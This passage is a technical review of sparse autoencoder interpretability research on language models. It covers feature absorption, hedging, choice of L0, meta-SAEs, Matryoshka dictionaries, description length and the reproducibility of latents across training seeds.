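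Most letters had one or two latents that clearly matched them, but no dictionary identified first letters as well as the probes did. In very sparse dictionaries, the matching latents rarely fired on words starting with other letters, but they missed many words starting with the right one. In dictionaries with a high L0, they fired on more of the right words and also on more of the wrong ones.

Chanin and colleagues counted some of the misses as ordinary splitting, which is harmless. For example, one dictionary had separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l", which together identify the letter well. To detect such splits, they trained probes on one latent, then two, and so on. They treated an extra latent as part of a split if it raised the F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, by more than 0.03.

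The "S" latent in a layer 3 dictionary shows the more troublesome kind of miss. It fires on most words that start with "S" but not on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly. A latent for "short", "SHORT" and other variants fires instead. Its direction has a similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth as much as the main "S" latent's direction has. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of the "S" direction to the reconstruction.

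The researchers then tested whether the model uses that contribution. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. When they removed the "S" direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared. So the model represents the first letter of "short" along the "S" direction and uses it to answer, but the dictionary includes that information in the "short" latent instead.

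Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a general measure of absorption:

1. Find the latent, or group of split latents, that best identifies a letter.
2. Collect the words on which none of them fires but the probe is right.
3. Estimate the effect of removing each latent that does fire.
4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
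5. Divide the number of cases by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

By this measure, they found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. It also appeared in dictionaries they trained for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The exact rates deserve less weight than the trend. The measure misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly, so it probably undercounts absorption. But Shi and colleagues note that it depends on three hand-set thresholds and has no estimate of false positives. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information from the word to the end of the prompt. The rates also come from a single task, spelling, which has an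 unusually strict hierarchy.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues used a version of the same test to compare training objectives. Their dictionaries all had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, and were trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. With BatchTopK, the absorption rate was 0.49, and each letter took three latents on average. With a Matryoshka loss, the rate was 0.05 and each letter took one, but the dictionary explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%. Since the model was the same, a difference this large must come from the objective. Shi and colleagues observe that the nested Matryoshka loss imposes a hierarchy without showing that the model uses it, so these results don't establish that the Matryoshka dictionary is the correct one.

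### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Absorption increases with width, but a dictionary with too few latents can mix separate features in one latent. Suppose a parent feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with its child on 10%, and the dictionary has room for only one latent, which encodes and decodes along the same direction. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child entirely, and the average squared error is 0.10. If it is turned about 17 degrees towards the child, the error when both are present drops from 1 to about 0.45, while the error when the parent is alone rises from 0 to about 0.08. The average falls to 0.07, so a latent that mixes the two features has a lower error than one that matches the parent.

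Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this feature hedging in *Feature Hedging* (2025). The reconstruction term of the loss causes hedging, whereas the sparsity term causes absorption. Hedging requires only correlated features, not a strict hierarchy. In their experiments with a one-latent SAE, a second feature that tended to occur with the first became a positive part of the latent, unless the L1 penalty was high. A second feature that tended to occur without the first became a negative part, and raising the penalty didn't help. An SAE with two latents recovered both correlated features correctly.

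Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction correct but adds a negative part for the child to its encoder. The researchers used this difference to measure hedging in real dictionaries. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, while also training an unextended copy on the same text. If the old latents' decoder directions had contained parts of features that the new latents now represent, those directions should lose them. The researchers therefore measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

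They did this for dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, but every dictionary had some. In one example, they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to represent links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. That latent had apparently been representing part of the missing feature.

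Narrowing a dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging, and widening it does the reverse. A mixed latent may not always be an error, though. Shi and colleagues point out that a model may itself store correlated features together, in which case a latent that merges them describes the model correctly, even though it doesn't match the separate properties of the data.

### The wrong number of active latents

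A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents may fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with artificial activations made from 50 perpendicular features, with 11 present on average. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent became a mixture of correlated features. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned some mixtures, but many latents stayed correct.

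At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had an average squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary built with exactly the right features had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly judge SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and that standard would favor the mixed dictionary over the correct one.

The reason resembles hedging. Suppose two features are present at strength 1 but only the first one's latent may fire, so the second is lost. Tilting the first latent by a small amount ε towards the second feature lowers the squared error on these inputs by about 2ε, and raises it by only about ε² on inputs where the first feature occurs alone. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, however rarely the two features occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. The proof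 assumes perpendicular features, a TopK rule, no offsets, and latents that encode and decode along the same direction.

The researchers checked the result by starting an SAE at the correct solution for five features, with two present on average. Training with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2 moved the SAE away from that solution. Latents for features that tended to occur together gained positive components of each other's features, and latents for features that tended to occur apart gained negative ones. In a language model, the second effect might put a negative "Harry Potter" component into a latent for French poetry because the two subjects rarely appear together. Starting with too low an L0 can also cause errors that persist after it is corrected. When the researchers began training the 50-feature SAE with an L0 of 2 and raised it to the correct 11, many latents stayed wrong, but the SAE recovered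 the features when they started at 20 and lowered it to 11.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of it. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions should overlap more. In the artificial data, the average overlap between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this method suggests an L0 of about 200 to 250. Small groups of latents also classified text best at roughly that L0. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

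This is good evidence that many dictionaries are too sparse, but weaker evidence for any particular L0. In some layers the overlap hardly changes over a wide range of L0, and the researchers recommend their method mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. In the first-letter experiments, the best single latents also occurred at a different L0, roughly 25 to 100 depending on the layer and the letter.

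Even a single layer may have no one correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. The best L0 also depends on the width of the dictionary, so an analyst can't choose the two separately. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average.

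### Splits that come from the objective

A large enough dictionary could contain a latent for blue squares even if the model had no feature for them, so finding one is poor evidence that the model does. When a general latent fails to fire on an input it should cover, the model needn't be treating that input as an exception. The experiments rule out such an exception for "short", because they show that the model represents the word's first letter in the usual way and uses it. Some splits are therefore caused by the training objective rather than by the model.

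A model might well have a separate feature for blue squares if it represented something about them that it didn't represent about blue things or squares in general. The artificial examples don't rule this out, because they stipulate the features, and Shi and colleagues caution that applying lessons from them to a trained model requires knowing how those features relate to what the model represents. If the model did have a separate feature, the latent's direction would include a part that represents neither blue nor square, and changing that part should change what the model does. Meta-SAEs, which break latents into simpler directions, can help look for such a part, but only an experiment on the model can show whether it affects what the model does.

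A feature can also split because it occupies several dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that such a feature must split if the reconstruction has to be accurate and fewer latents are allowed to fire than the feature has dimensions. In that case the model has one feature, and the autoencoder splits it because each latent describes only a single direction.

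Combining features explains only part of what a larger dictionary adds. A "blue square" latent contains no information that the "blue" and "square" latents lacked, so combining features can't account for novel latents like "make sure".

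## Are fine features built from simpler ones?

Feature splitting has two opposing interpretations. One is that the finest latents are the true features, and a small dictionary merges several of them into one latent. Bricken and colleagues conjectured this, expecting an unlimited dictionary to return tight clusters of very specific features. This view is a reason to train larger dictionaries. The other interpretation is that the true features are simpler and more general, and a large dictionary fills up with mixtures of them, which is a reason to decompose fine latents into simpler features.

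### The case for mixtures

A critic of the conjecture argued in 2024 that SAE latents can represent mixtures of features. A latent for a common pair of features, such as blue and square, can lower the loss more than a latent for a rare feature. A larger dictionary wouldn't necessarily add a latent for the rare feature, because if the common features occur in varying proportions, the SAE might use the extra latents for the same pair in different ratios.

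The critic applied this to the many latents for "the" in different kinds of mathematical prose. If the model has one feature for "the" and others for algebra and complex analysis, all nearly perpendicular, an SAE could learn "the in algebra" and "the in complex analysis", which would point in similar directions because both contain "the". A small dictionary would have room only for the most common combination, such as "the in mathematics", and a larger one would add rarer combinations. Mixtures would therefore produce the same tight clusters and gradual splitting as very specific true features, so neither observation favours one explanation over the other.

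The critic proposed penalising latents whose directions are similar. If the true features are nearly perpendicular, the penalty should do little harm to the reconstruction, and latents for missing features should appear. In the online discussion that followed, someone tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 was about 17 without the penalty and 18 with it. This mildly supports the second reading, but the trial didn't check whether the new latents were any better. A model may also represent related features in similar directions, and the penalty would then wrongly push them apart.

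In another reply, a commenter argued that with unlimited latents and data, an SAE could have a latent for every possible input. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent, but reveal nothing about how the model organises its activity. Reconstruction and sparsity alone therefore can't define the right level of detail. The commenter still preferred too much splitting to too little, because researchers can trace a computation through split features. But splitting can also lead to absorption. For example, a general deception latent might stop firing on deception in exams, making it an unreliable detector.

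### Taking latents apart

If fine latents are mixtures, it should be possible to recover the ingredients. Leask and colleagues tried to do this with a meta-SAE, a second sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of the first. It approximates each direction dᵢ as a sum of a few directions mⱼ from a much shorter list:

dᵢ ≈ Σⱼ gᵢⱼ mⱼ

The entries in the shorter list are meta-latents, and gᵢⱼ is the strength of meta-latent j in latent i. The meta-SAE receives no activations, so it has no information about when the latents fire.

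The researchers trained a meta-SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a dictionary for GPT-2 Small. It has 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which are active for each latent. Because 49,152 directions is a small training set for an SAE, the researchers went through it 2,000 times. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the directions. Random directions in 768 dimensions would compress far less well, so the latents share a good deal of structure.

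Many of the decompositions make sense:

| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | German; famous people; science; astronomy; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Sport; sports leagues; Ireland; an initial R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

To test this more widely, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each latent from text that activates it. For each meta-latent, they gave the model the descriptions and top examples of the latents that use it, and asked what those latents had in common. Then, for each of 1,000 latents, they showed the model the descriptions of that latent's meta-latents and five latent descriptions, the latent's own and four chosen at random. The model picked the right one 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

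The meta-latents also resemble the latents of small dictionaries trained on activations. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from a small dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They concluded that latents in large dictionaries are composed of latents in smaller ones.

### Can a latent with parts still be a unit?

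These results are evidence against the claim that an SAE's latents are atomic. They are weaker evidence that the meta-latents are the true features, because the meta-SAE leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained. If we ignore the average direction, explaining 55% corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.74 between a latent and its reconstruction, just above the 0.7 threshold Leask and colleagues use to match two GPT-2 latents.

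The missing 45% could be noise, further shared parts that four meta-latents can't cover, or what makes Einstein different from other people. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so if the Einstein direction contained only those three parts, it would be the same as Planck's, and later layers couldn't use it to tell the two men apart. The first letter of the name distinguishes Einstein from Planck, but it wouldn't distinguish him from another famous German scientist whose name starts with E.

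True features could give the same score. Suppose a model has a separate feature for each of 20 physicists, and each feature's direction is 0.74 times a shared "physicist" direction plus 0.67 times a direction of its own, with the shared and individual directions all perpendicular to one another. A meta-SAE with a single meta-latent for "physicist" would explain about 55% of the squared length of the features' directions. The 20 features would still be real, and the meta-latent could not replace them. Bricken and colleagues predicted such clusters because they expected features with similar effects to have similar directions.

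The other two findings don't settle the matter either. The matching test used random latents as the wrong answers, so "scientist" and "German" would usually be enough to pick out Einstein. Latents for Planck and Niels Bohr would have been harder to rule out. A meta-SAE's latents should resemble a small dictionary's whether the members of a cluster are mixtures or features in their own right. A small dictionary has to cover each cluster with a broad latent, and a meta-SAE has to do the same with the cluster's directions.

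Better evidence would come from changing the parts separately and seeing how the model responds. The researchers reported in an earlier account of the meta-SAE work that, in a test of editing a model's knowledge, meta-latents allowed more precise edits than whole latents. This suggests that some meta-latents correspond to parts the model uses, but it doesn't show that the rest of the Einstein direction does nothing.

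Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turned the method into a training penalty. The main SAE and the meta-SAE train alternately, and the main SAE's loss rises when its directions are easy for the meta-SAE to reconstruct. On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% but increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. A language model scored how well descriptions of the latents predicted the text they fire on. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, though only 51.6% of matched latents improved.

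The latents meant to be more atomic were often more specific. One latent for the word "too" split into two, one for its use in "too hot" and one for its use in "me too". In Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" split into one for the food and two for web cookies. These distinctions are useful, but the original "too" latent had a higher description score (0.73) than either of its replacements (0.68 and 0.17). When Levinson raised the penalty further, the latents' firing became more correlated and the reconstruction became much worse. He attributes this to a heavy penalty separating directions even when their overlap reflects real structure. He also accepts that a latent for Einstein may belong in the dictionary even though the concept can be broken into simpler ones.

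The two readings could each be right about different latents. "Blue square" may be only a sum of shared parts, while "Einstein" may also include something of its own. Reconstruction can't always show which reading is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose the level of detail without first knowing the true features.

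### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations. They imagine sending the activations to a friend as a list of active latents and their strengths, along with a decoder for turning the list back into activations. The decoder needs sending only once, so with enough data its cost per activation is negligible. The rest takes at most roughly

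L0 × (B + log₂ n) bits

per activation, where B is the number of bits for one strength and n is the dictionary size. Fewer active latents make the message shorter, but a longer dictionary makes each one more expensive to identify.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of describing an activation in GPT-2 Small, with seven bits for each strength:

| Description | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
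| All 768 numbers | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| 25,000 latents, L0 of 65 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One latent for every possible 128-token text | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last case, but its own formula gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin. It also loses 7% of the variance, while the other two lose none.

For feature splitting, the clearest example has two features, A and B, that are either on or off. Each is on for 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. The other has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. Sending a latent that is on with probability p takes an average of

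H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The two-latent dictionary takes 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of inputs and each occurs alone on 9%. The three-latent dictionary takes 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits, so splitting makes the description longer. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of inputs and each occurs alone on 2%, the three-latent dictionary takes 2 × H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.685 bits, so splitting makes it shorter.

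| A and B together | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents | L0, two latents | L0, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, so anyone choosing by sparsity alone would always split. Splitting gives a shorter description only when the features occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs, which is two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

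This is an improvement, but the difference between the two dictionaries comes entirely from the rule that each latent is coded separately. A code that accounted for how latents occur together would need 0.938 bits for either dictionary in the independent case and 0.680 bits in the correlated case, because the two dictionaries carry the same information. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that people need to be able to understand latents one at a time. That is a good reason for an analyst to prefer one dictionary, but it isn't evidence about which one the model uses.

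They allow one exception, for features arranged in a tree. An ordinary sparse dictionary might have separate latents for "bird" and "other animal". A tree-shaped code would first send whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. If animals appear on 10% of inputs and half of them are birds, the tree takes 0.569 bits per input instead of 0.573. L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.15, so sparsity would never favour keeping the general "animal" latent, whereas description length does. But the saving in this example is very small, and someone has to supply or find the tree.

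The researchers tried the method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error and compared their description lengths. Wide dictionaries with few active latents learned shapes close to whole digits, while narrow ones with many active latents learned small fragments. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes. The result is encouraging because nothing in the training specified strokes. But the best dictionary could depend on the allowed error, and the data were images, not a network's activations.

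Researchers still use description length as a criterion. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies it to 288 dictionaries for an image model, varying both the number of entries and the number of dimensions each entry can occupy. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which no dictionary that describes the data exactly has a shorter description than the atomic one. Without such conditions, description length selects a convenient level of detail, which depends partly on the frequencies in the data.

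### Several levels at once

Matryoshka SAEs avoid choosing a single level of detail. Bussmann and colleagues divide the dictionary into nested parts and add up the reconstruction errors:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α L_aux

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, and the sum runs over a list of sizes. The last term is standard and helps keep latents from going dead. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

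A two-latent example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first latent represents punctuation, the second represents commas, and the nested sizes are 1 and 2. The activation for a comma is p + c, where p and c are perpendicular directions of length 1. If the punctuation latent fires as it should, the squared error is 1 with the first latent alone and 0 with both. If the comma latent has absorbed punctuation, the first latent doesn't fire, so the error is 2 with the first latent alone and still 0 with both. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss. With λ = 0.1 and latent directions of length 1, it would reduce the L1 penalty by only about 0.06.

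This works only when the general latent is in an earlier part of the dictionary than the specific one. Within the same part, training still favours absorption. A short inner dictionary also tends to mix features, as any narrow dictionary does. Suppose punctuation occurs without a comma on 30% of inputs and with one on 10%, and the second latent fires only for commas. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the loss is lowest when the first latent points about 9 degrees away from "punctuation" towards "comma". In a one-latent dictionary the angle would be about 17 degrees, so the nested loss reduces the mixing but doesn't remove it. *HiPACE* (2026) similarly notes that the argument for recovering the parent direction needs an extra assumption, because the average activation also contains the child features.

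In practice, the method preserves general latents well. On artificial data with a known tree of features, it recovered nearly the right directions, while an ordinary SAE showed absorption. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words alongside latents for "Lily" and "Sue". The drop in Gemma's absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 is the strongest of these results, because the probes show that the model itself has the first-letter information. Latent directions also overlapped less than in other designs, and most quality measures stayed level or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000. Training took about 50% longer.

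Other tests show that nested training doesn't reliably produce a hierarchy. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that a Matryoshka SAE couldn't fully reconstruct artificial data in which features were correlated within and between levels. Matryoshka training also doesn't identify which latents are parents of which. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for parent-child pairs in SAEs trained on three image encoders. They linked latents by how often one fires when the other does, then checked whether the children were more specific than their parents and consistently fired together with them.

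Matryoshka training reduced ordinary absorption but left a softer kind, in which the parent fires more weakly as the child fires more strongly. With nested dictionary sizes, as in Bussmann and colleagues' design, the latents were mostly abstract, and children were not reliably more specific than their parents. Nesting the number of active latents instead worked better, and it was the only design to produce many hierarchies with more than two levels. The pattern was similar for all three encoders, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the difficulties to SAE training rather than to the models.

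Some hierarchies did reflect the model, however. In CLIP, an image encoder trained with captions, one general latent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look quite different, but the word "pool" connects them, so the grouping probably comes from CLIP's training on language.

Matryoshka SAEs make it easier to find features at several levels of generality, but they don't show that any one level is special. The analyst chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries, or the distribution from which training draws them, and this choice influences how general the first latents are. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

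### Looking for a plateau

If the number of features stopped rising as the dictionary grew, that would be more direct evidence of a privileged level of detail, because the limit might come from the network. In the parity experiment in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, the number did level off when the sparsity penalty was strong enough.

What levelled off, though, was not the number of latents. The paper calculates each latent's share pᵢ of the total strength across all inputs, and defines the number of effective features as

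F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them splits into two equal halves, F rises to about 4.76. If it instead loses 1% of its strength to a new, very specific latent, F rises to just 4.06. So a dictionary could gain many rare latents while F barely rose. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents were active, but F was only 5,600.

A plateau in F also doesn't show which features make it up, since two dictionaries could divide the same activations differently and have the same F. The paper therefore recommends using F to compare networks under identical SAE settings rather than reading it as an absolute count.

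The best support for an absolute count comes from two simple tasks, reversing a sequence and sorting one. Researchers compared transformers whose weights came directly from a human-readable program with transformers trained from scratch. Both kinds had about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting, even though the reversal program originally used 45 dimensions. When the researchers forced the networks into fewer dimensions than they had effective features, performance began to fall and eventually collapsed. Performance doesn't depend on how an SAE divides the activations, so this is independent evidence that the count reflects something the network needs. But these tasks involve very little superposition, meaning the features hardly overlap, which makes them much easier to count than the features of a language model.

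## Do two training runs find the same features?

Two dictionaries of different sizes will differ partly because one has room for more features. If two dictionaries have the same size, settings and training text but different seeds, any disagreement comes from their random starting weights, which have nothing to do with the model. Researchers have made this comparison many times, and usually between a third and three quarters of the latents reappear in a second run, depending on the model, the SAE and the definition of a match.

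### Pairing up the latents

An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,041 in another. Researchers must pair them up before counting how many agree. Leask and colleagues used nearest-neighbour matching, which pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary and allows several latents to have the same partner. One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. Researchers often call it Hungarian matching, after the algorithm that finds this pairing without trying every possibility.

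The two methods can give different counts when one run has split something that the other has not. Suppose latents A1 and A2 in the first run have these cosine similarities with B1 and B2 in the second:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and both count as matches at a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because this gives a higher total similarity than the alternative (1.55 versus 1.10). A2 then doesn't count as a match, because its similarity to B2 is only 0.60.

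In real dictionaries, this choice has mattered very little. It matters much more whether researchers compare only the decoder directions or also require the encoder weights to match.

### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the stricter test. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched the two SAEs' latents one-to-one twice, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

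By this test, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. Most latents were paired with either a close counterpart or a fairly unrelated latent, with few in between, so a slightly different threshold probably wouldn't change the percentage much. Paulo and Belrose call the latents without a counterpart "orphans".

They then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero. If the trend holds, each new run will produce some latents that no earlier run found.

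Not all orphans are noise. The researchers had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent fires. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan, which the other SAE did not learn, fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1.

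The overlap also falls as the dictionary gets wider and as k, the number of latents allowed to fire, goes up, and it rises with longer training. Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption isn't the main cause of the disagreement, because sparser dictionaries and longer training make absorption worse but make runs agree more. For two dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the overlap was only 30%. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs.

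Experiments on artificial data suggest two reasons why width might matter. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on activations built from known features, and measured agreement as the average similarity of matched latents. With 160 latents for 80 features, the SAEs matched the true features well (0.95), but two runs matched each other less well (0.77). Several latents can match one feature equally well, and different runs keep different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, the SAEs matched the true features at 0.75 and each other at 0.60, because they had room for only some of the features.

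Limited dictionary size affects rare features most. In a dictionary that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia 160M, the latents that fired least often had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners in another run, compared with 0.96 for those that fired most often. This fits the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found for Claude 3 Sonnet. If a concept has about an even chance of getting its own latent, the random seed may determine whether it gets one.

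### Ninety-six runs

Nine runs are too few to say how reliably any one latent comes back. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. All 96 saw the same billion tokens in the same order. The researchers took one run as a reference and gave each of its latents a reappearance probability:

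p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a match for latent i) / 95

Here, two latents from different runs match if their decoder directions have a similarity of at least 0.7, so this is nearest-neighbour matching on the decoder alone. A latent is stable if it has a match in at least 91 of the other 95 runs (p̂ ≥ 0.95) and unstable if it has a match in four or fewer (p̂ ≤ 0.05).

Many latents recur in nearly every run, a smaller group recurs in almost none, and relatively few fall in between. A latent that is missing from a second run would therefore often be missing from a third and fourth as well. The average probability of recurring, p̂, is about 0.75, which is also the share of latents that two runs typically have in common by this test.

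Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for other kinds of SAE on the same layer. One of these, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to work at several values of k.

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
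| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 dictionaries are by far the most stable, but they also reconstruct worst. Poorer reconstruction can't fully explain the differences in stability, because JumpReLU at an L0 of 93 explains as much variance as TopK at 80 and has a third as many unstable latents. In the table, TopK runs overlap less when more latents are allowed to be active, which Paulo and Belrose also found.

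These percentages are approximate, since another table in the paper gives 8% unstable and 45% stable for what appears to be the same TopK setting. The unstable share also varies by layer and model. In GPT-2, 22% of latents were unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10, while in Gemma 2 2B fewer than 5% were unstable at each of the three layers tested. Wider dictionaries were not always less stable. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

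### Why the headline figures differ

Paulo and Belrose found that two runs share 42% of their latents, while Gerasimov and colleagues found about 75%. The difference in how they paired latents explains almost none of this gap. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried one-to-one matching, the matched latents overlapped by about 98% with those they had already matched. Paulo and Belrose found that nearest-neighbour matching left their count essentially unchanged.

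The encoder test probably explains much more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied both tests to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of latents had a close match by decoder direction, but fewer than 2% passed the strict test on both encoder and decoder. So latents from two runs can add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction but activate on different inputs.

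The two studies also trained their autoencoders on different activations. Paulo and Belrose used the output of an MLP in Pythia, while Gerasimov and colleagues used the residual stream of GPT-2 and half as many latents. The effect of using an MLP instead of the residual stream is hard to predict, because Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in the MLPs for GPT-2 but not for Pythia.

Some of the other figures measure different things. Gerasimov and colleagues call 52% of latents stable, but their test requires a latent to reappear in nearly all of 95 runs, which is much stricter than requiring it to reappear in one. Song and colleagues report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, but this is an average similarity, not a share of latents. It could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, or that three quarters of the pairs have 0.97 and the rest about 0.3. They also chose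 the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE.

The studies disagree about more than definitions. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1, while the other two studies found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) mention in *Ablating Archetypes* that different numbers of dead latents in the SAEs could explain this. Song and colleagues did find that many latents in their L1 dictionary rarely fired, which lowered its average. Nobody has yet run both measurements on the same dictionaries to settle the question.

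### How much the unstable latents matter

Instability would be a minor problem if it affected only latents that do little. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents tend to be about spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". The word "substring" appears in 39% of these descriptions, but in only 11% of those for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents more often mention phrases and their roles in a sentence.

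The researchers switched off a random sample of stable latents and, separately, a sample of unstable latents four times as large. Four unstable latents together fire more often than one stable latent, so the comparison was biased towards finding a larger effect from the unstable latents. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activation.

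But Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important latents were less reproducible than random ones in five of the ten models they tested. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions suffer when the SAE leaves one out. In those five models, on average 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

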